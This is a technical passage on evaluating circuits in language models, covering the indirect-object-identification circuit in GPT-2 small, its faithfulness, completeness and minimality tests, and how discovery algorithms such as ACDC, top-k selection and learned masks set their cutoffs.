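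With better scoring, circuits still varied when prompts were rephrased. When Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each verb-agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits barely overlapped. Méloux and colleagues found high overlap for paraphrases, but this need not conflict with Wu and colleagues' result, since they averaged scores over whole datasets and did not paraphrase verb agreement. Training models with few non-zero weights did not clearly help either. It increased the overlap between templates' circuits, but for one of the two tasks, the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks rose by a similar amount.

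Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. That definition would guarantee stability within a task, but the circuit would then define the task it is supposed to explain. One could instead accept an explanation with several alternatives, one for each group of templates. Blanchard allows that a list of alternatives can be a good answer to a general question, such as why pigeons peck, even if it is a bad explanation of one peck.

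### An old circuit on new prompts

Researchers can also keep a circuit fixed and change the prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this with a well-known circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification. That circuit supposedly relies on suppressing the repeated name, so Nainani and colleagues added text that repeated both names, as in "After Anna and Tom left the office, Anna was happy. Tom sent a message to". A second variant mentioned the right answer three times. On 200 prompts of each type, the average logit differences were:

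| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Right answer appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Right answer appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better than the whole model on prompts that its supposed method could not solve, because researchers had ablated the rest of the model. In the circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive input only from the second mention of "Tom", because the other paths had mattered little on the original prompts. With those paths ablated, the heads could respond only to "Tom", so the circuit always suppressed the wrong answer. In the full model, one of the suppressing heads divided its attention between the second "Tom" and the second "Anna".

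Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. The new circuits used all the same heads as the original and differed only by some added edges, with edge overlaps of 92% and 85%. The set of heads was therefore stable, even though the original circuit no longer matched the model's behaviour.

Later work suggests that the signals between heads are less stable than the heads. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced which directions in earlier components' outputs cause a head to attend to a particular word. For indirect object identification, GPT-2's circuits fell into groups according to the order of the names, while Pythia's depended more on the wording. When they gave models the task in four languages, the same components often reappeared but the signals between them differed. Whether a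 researcher finds one circuit across the languages or several could therefore depend on whether they compare heads or signals.

### Four measures, three components

Effect size, specificity, proportionality and stability can rank the same components in four different orders. In this invented example, effect size is the average drop in the logit difference across ten sentence templates when a component is patched. Specificity here means selectivity, the share of a component's total effect across several tasks that occurs in the task of choosing the name. Proportionality is the share of the component's detail, in bits, that affects the logit difference. Stability is the share of templates on which the effect is at least half its average.

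| Component | Effect size | Specificity | Proportionality | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early MLP | 2.0 | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Name direction in one head | 1.2 | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| Single neuron | 0.3 | 80% | 50% | 70% |

The early MLP ranks first on effect size and stability, the neuron on specificity, and the name direction on proportionality. Each component's four ranks add up to 8, so all three tie. Multiplying the four scores instead puts the name direction first, with 0.36 against about 0.13 for the MLP and 0.08 for the neuron. But if a researcher cares more about stability and cubes that score before multiplying, the direction falls to 0.09 and the MLP overtakes it. Expressing every measure in bits would not determine how much weight each should get.

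A combined score would also hide why a component did well or badly. The name direction's stability of 50% might mean that it lowers the logit difference by 2.4 on five templates and has no effect on the other five. It would then be a strong candidate for a circuit for the first five templates and irrelevant to a circuit for the rest, but an average gives it the same middling score for both.

It seems better to use each measure for a separate decision. Proportionality helps a researcher choose the units before scoring them, and effect size then measures each unit's contribution. Stability indicates which prompts the result holds for. Selectivity matters most if the researcher claims that a component is specific to the task, or plans to alter it without disturbing other behaviour.

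## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality in the first large circuit study

Scores for single components do not show whether the circuit they form is good. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three criteria for testing a circuit as a whole and applied them to one they had found in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification. To their knowledge, their study was the largest attempt at the time to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. Nainani and colleagues later ran the same circuit on altered prompts.

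### The task and the ablation

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated the prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, with the two names in either order. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

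To run a circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every attention head outside it with an average rather than with zero, which gave noisy results. They averaged over prompts with three different names, such as "When Ruth and Paul went to the store, Emma gave a drink to", which have no single right answer. An average over the original prompts would have preserved a useful clue, since every one of them repeats a name. They also averaged within each template, so that an ablated head would still carry grammatical information such as the position of the verb.

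They treated each head at each position as a separate unit, so a head could belong to the circuit at "to" and be ablated everywhere else. Their circuit uses 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%, but only 1.1% of the pairs of head and position. (The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the conference website counts 28 heads.)

The tests left every MLP intact, so "the circuit alone" means the 26 heads plus all 12 MLPs. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all 11 together reduced the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the wrong name had the higher logit on average. The tests therefore examine which attention heads belong to the mechanism, but not which MLPs do.

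### Twenty-six heads in seven classes

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching, which measures one head's direct effect on a chosen target. They inserted the head's activation from a prompt with three different names, froze all the other heads, and recorded the value the target then computed. In a final run on the original prompt, they replaced only the target's value with the recorded one and measured the logit difference.

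With the logits as the target, only a few heads in the last layers had large effects. Next they looked for the heads that determine where those heads attend, and then for the heads that supply *their* information. The search produced these classes:

| Class | Heads | Active at | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
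| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal where the repeated name was |
| Induction heads | 4 | Second "John" | Produce a similar signal by attending to "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | "to" | Steer the name movers away from both mentions of "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
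| Backup name movers | 8 | "to" | Copy the name if the name movers are ablated |

The "S" in "S-inhibition heads" stands for the subject, John. These heads pass on both his name and his position in the sentence, but the position matters more. Reversing only the position signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing only the name signal lowered it to 1.77.

Wang and colleagues also tested prompts that repeat both names, as Nainani and colleagues later did. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. This result supports their account of what the heads do, which the three criteria do not test. They concede, however, that someone could have found these prompts without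 knowing the circuit.

They discovered the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. When they ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They suspect this happens because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards robustness. Among the heads not in other classes, they kept the eight whose effect after this ablation was above 2%. They call this choice arbitrary, but add that the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

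### Faithfulness

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when every head outside the circuit $C$ is ablated, and let $F(M)$ be the average for the full model. The circuit is faithful if this gap is small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

Wang and colleagues report that the circuit's logit difference falls 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of it. But in a table of minimality tests in the appendix to their 2022 paper, the whole circuit scores only 2.62, which would be 74%.

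For comparison, the researchers assembled a "naive" circuit of 13 heads. It has the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads, but no backup or negative name movers. Its gap was 0.1, so it came within 3% of the model's logit difference with half as many heads as the full circuit.

The naive circuit is clearly ahead on this criterion, although Wang and colleagues describe the two circuits' scores as comparable. According to the appendix, removing the two negative heads from the full circuit raises its score from 2.62 to 4.07, while leaving out heads that support the answer should lower the score. A circuit that lacks both kinds of head can therefore match the model's average partly because the omissions offset each other, which may explain the naive circuit's lead.

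### Completeness

Wang and colleagues illustrate the need for a second criterion with an imaginary model that contains two identical chains of components, either of which can do the task alone. One chain is a perfectly faithful circuit, but an explanation that includes only that chain omits half of what the model uses. Removing the chain from both the circuit and the model exposes the omission, because the model still works even though the circuit has nothing left.

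A circuit is complete if the two stay close whichever set of heads, $K$, one removes from both:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

Here $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in $K$, and $M \setminus K$ is the model without them. If $K$ is empty, the formula reduces to faithfulness, so a complete circuit must also be faithful.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers sampled them in three ways. They drew 10 subsets at random, they removed each class of heads in turn, and they ran 10 searches that built up a subset head by head to make the gap as large as possible. The random subsets and the classes produced only small gaps. The searches produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. (It is a coincidence that the circuit also recovers 87%.)

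So the circuit is incomplete by its designers' own definition, as they acknowledge. It is also hard to tell what is missing, because most of the subsets found by the searches mix different types of heads. One consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. If removing all the name movers had caused the largest gap, the researchers would have known to look for more heads that copy names.

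In many of the easier tests, which removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the model scored much higher than the naive circuit after the same removal. Without its name movers, for example, the naive circuit has no other heads assigned to copying "Mary", whereas the model has backups. Adding 13 heads improved the circuit's performance under typical removals, but the searches for the worst removals still found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

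### Minimality

The whole model is always faithful and complete, so a third criterion has to rule out unnecessary heads. Testing each head by removing it alone from the circuit could discard the backup heads that completeness requires, because removing a backup might change the score very little while the name movers are intact.

Wang and colleagues therefore allow the tester to remove other heads first. A circuit is minimal if, for each head $v$, there is some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which this difference is large:

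$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

This version of the formula comes from a figure caption because the one in the body of the paper has a misprint. In the imaginary model with two chains, removing one component from the first chain changes nothing, because the second chain still works. If the whole second chain is also removed, as the set $K$, removing that component destroys the behaviour. Every component in both chains passes the minimality test in this way, so the two chains together are minimal as well as complete.

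For most heads in the real circuit, the researchers chose the rest of the head's class as $K$, but some heads needed a more careful choice. These are five of the 26 tests:

| Head tested | Heads removed first | Score before and after removing the head | Change as a share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duplicate-token head | The other two duplicate-token heads | 1.90 → 0.60 | 37% |
| A negative name mover | The other negative name mover | 3.13 → 4.07 | 26% |
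| A name mover | None | 2.62 → 2.26 | 10% |
| Another name mover | The other two name movers | 1.91 → 2.11 | 6% |
| A backup name mover | All other name movers, including backup and negative ones | 0.45 → 0.41 | 1% |

Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's logit difference, which Wang and colleagues counted as non-trivial. They concluded that the circuit includes no irrelevant heads, though some contribute little. The weakest heads barely reach 1%, and the duplicate-token head's effect is more than 30 times as large.

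The effect of removing a head can depend heavily on $K$, as the last backup head in the table shows. Removing it changes the score by 0.04, but only after 12 other heads have been removed. That change is 1% of the intact model's score but 9% of the 0.45 that remained by then. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would be lower because 12 other heads must be removed first, but the minimality criterion ignores this. Each head also has about 33 million possible sets $K$, and it meets the criterion if any one of them works. Failing to find a suitable set is therefore weak evidence that a head is superfluous, unless the search was thorough.

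In the fourth test, removing the name mover raised the score instead of lowering it, presumably because other heads more than made up for the loss. The head still passes because the criterion ignores the sign of the change, which is also why a negative name mover passes.

Minimality in this sense also doesn't rule out a smaller faithful circuit. The naive circuit has half as many heads as the full one and matches the model's average more closely. More generally, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that a circuit can keep working when several components are removed together, even if removing any one of them breaks it. For example, if one head adds 0.5 to the logit difference and another subtracts 0.5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, although removing either one alone would change it.

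### "All" and "only"

Craver's ideal is to describe "all and only" the relevant components. Completeness corresponds fairly well to "all", and minimality to "only". The 26-head circuit does better on minimality, but that test is easier to pass, because a head needs only one favourable subset to stay in the circuit, while a single bad subset shows that the circuit is incomplete.

Removing other parts first also reveals redundant parts, such as kidneys, that the matched experiments of Craver and colleagues can miss. Under the minimality criterion, a researcher would remove one kidney and then test the other, which would easily pass.

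Unlike a kidney, which normally works at the same time as the other, a backup name mover head does little until the name movers fail. Craver and colleagues require a component to lie causally between the input and the output. A backup that contributed nothing while the name movers were intact would not meet this requirement on an ordinary prompt, yet a circuit without it would be incomplete in Wang and colleagues' sense. Wang and colleagues informally describe a complete circuit as including every component the model *uses*, but their formula also covers components that the model *would* use if others were missing. Someone could reasonably leave the backups out when explaining one ordinary answer, but would need them to predict what happens after an ablation.

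Faithfulness has no exact counterpart in Craver's mutual manipulability test, because that test assesses one part at a time and faithfulness is a property of a set. To test a head for mutual manipulability, a researcher changes that head and leaves the rest of the model running. To measure faithfulness, the researcher keeps the chosen heads and ablates the others. Each of 26 heads could pass Craver's test even if the 26 together failed to produce the answer, for instance because they all depended on a head outside the set.

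Researchers still assess circuits by these criteria, as in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), but they often simplify them. To test completeness, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* removes the entire circuit once instead of searching through its subsets. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures minimality as the fraction of the model's edges that the circuit keeps.

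## How discovery algorithms set the cutoff

Wang and colleagues assembled their 26-head circuit by hand and called their 2% cutoff for backup heads arbitrary. An automated search applies one setting to the whole network. Depending on the algorithm, that setting is a tolerance for each edge, a number of edges, a share of the total effect, or a penalty on size. These settings can produce different circuits from the same network.

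The algorithms can be compared on an invented network in which four edges, A, B, C and D, lead straight to the output. The KL divergence from the full model measures the damage from removing edges. A and B carry the same signal, and either is enough, so removing only one of them does no damage, but removing both raises the divergence by 1. C and D each carry a separate signal, and removing either raises the divergence by 0.08, whatever else is missing.

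### A tolerance for each edge

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching experiments that researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), works as follows:

1. Choose a tolerance, τ, and start with the whole network as the circuit.
2. Go through the components from the output back to the input, and try each edge into a component in turn.
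3. Remove the edge by giving it the activation from a corrupted prompt. Edges removed earlier keep their corrupted activations.
4. If the KL divergence rises by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.

If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current circuit and $e$ the edge, the condition for leaving the edge out is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{e\}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

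In the four-edge network, with τ = 0.1 and the edges in alphabetical order, the search goes like this:

| Edge tried | Rise in divergence | Decision | Divergence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Leave out | 0 |
| B | 1 | Put back | 0 |
| C | 0.08 | Leave out | 0.08 |
| D | 0.08 | Leave out | 0.16 |

The circuit is B alone. Its divergence is 0.16, which exceeds τ even though no single removal raised the divergence by more than τ, because the condition limits each rise and not their sum. Removing a hundred edges like C would bring the divergence to 8. The rises also add up in real networks. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the search on a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters used a τ of 0.00063, and the finished circuit had a divergence of 0.499 on new prompts, about 790 times τ.

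If the search tries B before A, the circuit is A alone. The two circuits do equally well and share no edges. Conmy and colleagues found the same in a tiny transformer. They also report better results on one task, continuing a repeated sequence, when they tried the heads within a layer in increasing order of index. The indices are only labels, and shuffling them wouldn't change what the network computes.

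ACDC became known for its result on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the network's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had identified by hand. The 68 edges included all five types of component in the manual circuit, but only about a quarter of the 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction of it. That run measured the difference in probability between valid and invalid years, rather than the KL divergence, and set the threshold τ to 0.01585.

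Conmy and colleagues nevertheless recommend the KL divergence as the default, because it penalises departures from the full model's output in either direction. If the search instead maximises the logit difference, removing a head that opposes the answer counts as an improvement, so the circuit can end up doing the task better than the model. In one early run on indirect object identification, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 as the search removed edges, while the full model's was about 3.55.

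Even so, ACDC found the opposing heads only when τ was very small. With τ = 0.0575, it kept nine heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26, but neither of the two negative name movers. With τ = 0.00398, it kept 443 edges, including some from the negative name movers, and several heads outside Wang and colleagues' 26. No value of τ in between is known to include the negative name movers without also including those extra heads.

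### A fixed number of edges or features

A researcher who already has a score for every edge can keep the *k* highest-scoring edges. In the four-edge network, removing either A or B alone from the intact model has no effect, so each scores 0, while C and D score 0.08 each. Keeping the top two edges, C and D, gives a circuit with a divergence of 1, far worse than the 0.16 that ACDC achieved with a single edge. The scores measure the effect of removing each edge from the intact model, whereas ACDC measures each edge again after earlier edges have been removed, when removing B increases the divergence by 1 instead of 0. To do this, ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge.

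The highest-scoring edges may also fail to form a connected circuit. For example, the edge from component Y to component X might score 0.9, the edge from Z to the output 0.5, and the edge from X to the output 0.2. Keeping the top two edges gives Y→X and Z→output, but Y→X can't affect the output without X→output. A greedy method avoids this by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. It adds Z→output, then X→output, and only then Y→X. The greedy circuit is connected at every size, but the method sometimes has to add a weak edge before it can add a strong one that depends on it.

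*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* illustrates how much a circuit's performance can depend on the method used to select its edges. On a copying task, it compared circuits found by ACDC with circuits made of the same number of top-scoring edges under EAP-IG. In the four larger of the five models, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to recover half the accuracy.

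A fixed size makes most sense when each member of the circuit adds work. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, use a language model to describe each feature they keep, so the work grows with the number of features. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a network that stands in for part of the original model and whose features can write directly to several later layers. They keep between 50 and 800 features per prompt, counting a feature again if it is active at another position. They concentrate on circuits of up to 200 features because they think people struggle to understand circuits with 400 or more.

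Chen and colleagues also reconsider features near the cutoff, since a feature that does little alone may matter in combination. They pair each of these features with eight sampled from the part of the circuit that is safely above the cutoff, and calculate

$$\text{synergy} = M(\text{both}) - M(\text{first}) - M(\text{second})$$

where $M$ is how much of the metric the features recover. If the typical synergy is positive, the feature moves up the ranking. This helps with AND pairs but does nothing for interchangeable edges such as A and B, whose synergy is negative and so earns no bonus. On indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, the averages were:

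| Features per prompt | KL divergence, scores only | KL divergence, with synergy | Faithfulness, scores only | Faithfulness, with synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The correction helps most when the circuit is small, and by 200 features it makes no difference. Even at 50 features, the gain of 0.11 is small compared with the standard deviation between prompts, which was about 0.6. A circuit of 200 features, the largest they consider readable, recovers less than half of the logit difference.

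### A share of the total influence

A researcher can also rank the components by contribution and add them in order until they account for a chosen share of the total. In the earlier example, ten heads contribute 0.3 each and 134 contribute 0.003 each. A share of 80% requires all ten large heads and no small ones, while 90% requires the ten large heads plus 21 small ones, and 95% requires the ten plus 78 small ones. If all 144 heads contributed equally, 80% would require 116 of them. The size of the circuit therefore depends on how concentrated the effects are, whereas a top-ten rule always returns ten heads.

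A cutoff set as a share of the total is also less sensitive to the choice of units. Suppose a researcher splits one of the large heads into 100 directions that contribute 0.003 each. A tolerance of 0.01 would keep the whole head but discard every direction. With a share cutoff, the directions' combined 0.3 still counts toward the total, although the circuit may keep only some of them.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) applies this kind of cutoff to attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. There are separate settings for nodes (the features) and edges, since a feature that belongs in the graph may still have many negligible connections. To rank the features, one has to include influence that passes through other features. Let $W$ be the matrix of direct influences, with absolute values scaled so that the inputs to each node add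 up to 1. Then $W^2$ contains the influences that take two steps, $W^3$ those that take three, and the total is

$$W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots = (I - W)^{-1} - I$$

The sum is finite because the graph has no loops. If one feature provides 60% of the input to a second, and the second provides 50% of the output's input, the first has an indirect influence of 30% on the output. If it also provides 10% of the output's input directly, its total influence is 40%.

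A circuit that keeps 80% of the influence does not necessarily keep 80% of the behaviour. Features early and late in a chain both get credit for what passes along it, so the influences have to be rescaled to add up to 100%. The scores also describe the intact graph, before anything is removed. In the four-edge network, keeping 80% of the influence selects C and D, the same bad circuit that the top-two rule selected. A researcher has to run the pruned circuit to find out how much behaviour is lost.

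### Learned masks

Another approach adjusts all the edges together. Each edge $e$ gets a mask, $m_e$, between 0 and 1, and carries a blend of its clean and corrupted activations:

$$m_e \, a_e(x) + (1 - m_e)\, a_e(x')$$

Training leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts only the masks, so as to minimise the damage plus a penalty on size:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_m) + \lambda \sum_e m_e$$

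At the end, the researcher rounds every mask to 0 or 1. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. Some versions let the researcher set a target size and adjust the penalty during training to reach it.

In the four-edge network, with masks that are exactly 0 or 1, the best circuit for any λ below 0.08 is C, D and either A or B, which has no divergence. For λ between 0.08 and 1, the best circuit is A or B alone, and above 1 it is empty. So λ is also a cutoff on effect size, but it applies to an edge's effect within the finished circuit. Unlike the top-two rule, it never discards both A and B to keep C and D. It still gives no reason to prefer A to B, so the choice between them depends on the starting values of the masks or some accident of training.

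Mask values between 0 and 1 can cause trouble when they are rounded. Suppose a component adds A's and B's signals and caps the sum at 1. Masks of 0.5 on both edges then do as well as a mask of 1 on one of them, at the same penalty. Even if the masks performed perfectly before rounding, rounding might keep both edges or neither. Training methods therefore often use penalties that push masks towards 0 or 1.

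*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that the search can be efficient. It says that Edge Pruning, a method of this kind that Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, found circuits in GPT-2 with less than half as many edges as ACDC's or EAP's at equal faithfulness. It also worked on CodeLlama-13B, which is about 100 times larger than the models automated methods usually handled. To give each edge its own mask, Edge Pruning stores the outputs of earlier components separately instead of only their running sum.

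An optimiser with thousands of masks to adjust may find a circuit where there is none. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by scrambling a small network's weights so that it no longer had the behaviour, then searching it for circuits that imitated the original network. A mask-learning method had some success, especially when it replaced activations with zeros. They conclude that the mask-learning method is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that do not exist.

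### Choosing the setting

Researchers still have to choose τ, *k*, the share or λ. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a four-layer model that completes documentation for Python code by predicting the name of the next variable, a task for which other researchers had found a circuit by hand:

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
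| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Found by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the manual one, so a researcher who trusted the manual circuit would choose the larger τ. But on average both circuits give a wrong variable name a higher score than the correct one, so a researcher who wanted to reproduce the model's behaviour would choose the smaller τ, which gives more than seven times as many edges.

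Most tasks have no manual circuit to compare with. For its copying task, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* set τ for each of five Pythia models in four steps:

1. Run ACDC with 11 values of τ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 down to 0.000001.
2. Plot each circuit's size against its KL divergence on 225 other prompts, and discard any circuit if another is both smaller and closer to the model. The circuits that remain form a Pareto curve, along which a smaller circuit always means a larger divergence.
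3. Keep circuits that retain at least 80% of the model's accuracy, have a divergence below 0.5, and fall within the size range that the researchers expected for that model.
4. Have a person choose one of the circuits that pass.

The last column below shows how large the circuit would have been with the next higher and the next lower value of τ:

| Model | Edges in model | Chosen τ | Edges in circuit | KL divergence | Accuracy retained | Edges at neighbouring τ |
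|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 436 | 0.238 | 85.0% | 295 and 590 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 0.00063 | 1,396 | 0.284 | 96.3% | 904 and 2,138 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 0.00025 | 3,444 | 0.285 | 96.8% | 2,073 and 5,949 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 939 | 0.485 | 94.1% | 551 and 1,425 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 0.00063 | 2,097 | 0.499 | 94.1% | 1,197 and 3,770 |

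The Pareto curve removes settings that are plainly worse than another, but the filters and the person determine how much divergence to accept for a smaller circuit. The limit of 0.5 seems to have mattered for the two largest models, whose circuits only just satisfy it. The filter on expected size is harder to defend, because it builds the researchers' expectations into a result that readers might take as evidence about how large circuits are.

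The choice of τ can also distort comparisons between models. Pythia-1.4b's circuit has 39% fewer edges than Pythia-410m's, although the two networks have the same number of edges in total. This doesn't show that the larger model does the task more economically, because the researchers chose a τ for it that was 2.5 times as high. If they had used the higher τ for both models, the circuits would have been almost the same size, with 2,073 edges for Pythia-410m and 2,097 for Pythia-1.4b. With the lower τ, Pythia-1.4b's circuit would have been slightly larger than Pythia-410m's, at 3,770 edges compared with 3,444.

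### Circuits from different inputs

After fixing τ for each model, the researchers tested whether the circuits ACDC finds depend on how common the words in the prompts are. Each prompt consisted of five words, then a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again, and the model had to continue with the target. In each condition, the words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of them. The researchers generated three independent datasets for each of these five conditions and found 75 circuits across the five models.

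In four of the models, circuits for rarer words were larger. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which is only weak evidence that they specialise. In Pythia-1.4b, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so switching to a new dataset from the same band changed the circuit nearly as much as switching to a different band.

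To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers took the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. If the edges found only with rare words did something special for rare words, adding them should have improved accuracy mainly on rare words. But added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy rose by 0.756 on an edge set's own condition and by 0.733 on the others. The researchers call this "phantom specialization".

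The edges common to all five conditions kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in the four larger models. This would be expected if the network has many interchangeable routes, like A and B, and the search keeps a different selection of them each time. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions would then discard most of the routes, while requiring only three would keep enough of them.

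The researchers also found that EAP-IG ranked between 59% and 84% of the condition-specific edges too low to include in a circuit of the same size. Most condition-specific edges were therefore marginal, and small differences between datasets could put them on either side of the cutoff.

To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and give a memorised answer, depending on the first token. Separate ablations showed that six of the networks used different components for the two rules. In these networks, circuits for different rules had an overlap of only 0.211, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The main finding also largely held for verb agreement, although circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger there, and one model showed a small but significant advantage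 for circuits on their own band. The study did not look for specialisation at particular positions in the prompt or among features within a component.

A looser evaluation would have hidden much of this. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains any of them, which restores edges the cutoff discarded and leaves the cutoff with little effect. When the researchers evaluated the edges common to all five conditions this way, accuracy rose by 0.22 to 0.85, with the largest rise in Pythia-1.4b.

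### Scoring a method at many sizes

Researchers who want to compare algorithms rather than explain a behaviour can avoid choosing a single cutoff. Conmy and colleagues treated circuits found by hand as correct and varied each method's setting over a wide range. At each setting, they recorded the share of the hand-found circuit's edges that the method found and the share of other edges it wrongly included. Plotting the first share against the second gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect method.

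On indirect object identification with the KL divergence, ACDC had an area under the curve of 0.869, compared with 0.823 for a mask-learning method and 0.789 for a top-*k* method. With the logit difference, the order reversed, with ACDC at 0.589 and the top-*k* method at 0.836. On Greater-Than, ACDC scored 0.853 with the KL divergence but only 0.461 with the probability difference, the metric used to find its 68-edge circuit. So that circuit was a good result from a metric that performed badly across the whole range of settings. Conmy and colleagues also warn that the manual circuits probably include superfluous edges and lack important ones.

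The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) needs no answer key for its language-model tasks. Mueller and colleagues combine the faithfulness of circuits of many sizes into two scores. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the edges, the scores are in essence

$$\int_0^1 f(k)\, dk \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\, dk$$

These scores match the two goals that Mueller and colleagues distinguish. A high first score means that a method's circuits improve performance, and a low second score means that they stay close to the full model. Suppose one method's circuits have faithfulness 0.4, 0.8 and 1 at three sizes, and another's have 0.5, 1.6 and 1. Averaged over the sizes, the second method's first score is better, at 1.03 against 0.73. The first method does better on the second score, with a distance of 0.27 against 0.37, because the second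 method's circuit with faithfulness 1.6 outperforms the model it is supposed to explain.

EAP-IG did best on average in the benchmark's original comparison, but its small circuits did badly on the copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. These results do not contradict each other, because the tasks and measures differ. An average over sizes can also hide poor performance at the size a researcher wants. Circuits with more than half of the network's edges make up half the range of the integrals above, although hardly anyone would offer such a circuit as an explanation. Giving small circuits more weight would address this, but someone would have to choose the weights.

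### Looking for a natural break

A cutoff would be easier to justify if the scores fell into two groups with a gap between them. The example with ten large heads and 134 small ones has such a gap by design, so every cutoff between 0.003 and 0.3 gives the same ten heads. In a real network, a gap would show up as a range of settings over which the circuit stays the same size.

The neighbouring thresholds in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* show no such range. Each increase in τ, by a factor of about 2.5, shrank the circuit by between 26% and 44% in all five models. This evidence is limited because it covers three thresholds per model on one task, and because the rise that ACDC measures for an edge depends on what it has already removed. The transcoder circuits in Chen and colleagues' study also improved gradually between 50 and 200 features, without levelling off. However, neither study was designed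 to find a gap, and some other behaviour might have one.

People often look instead for an elbow, the point at which a curve of ranked scores stops falling steeply and flattens out. An elbow can appear even when there is no gap. Suppose the edge at rank *r* has a score of 1/*r*, so the scores are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and so on. Halving the cutoff always doubles the number of edges, so no cutoff is special. On ordinary axes, the curve still drops sharply and then runs almost flat. A common way to locate the elbow is to rescale both axes to run from 0 to 1 and find where the curve's slope is −1. With $N$ edges, this happens at rank $\sqrt{N}$. The elbow is at rank 10 if the researcher plots 100 edges and at rank 100 if they plot 10,000, even though the first 100 scores are identical. On logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line with no elbow.

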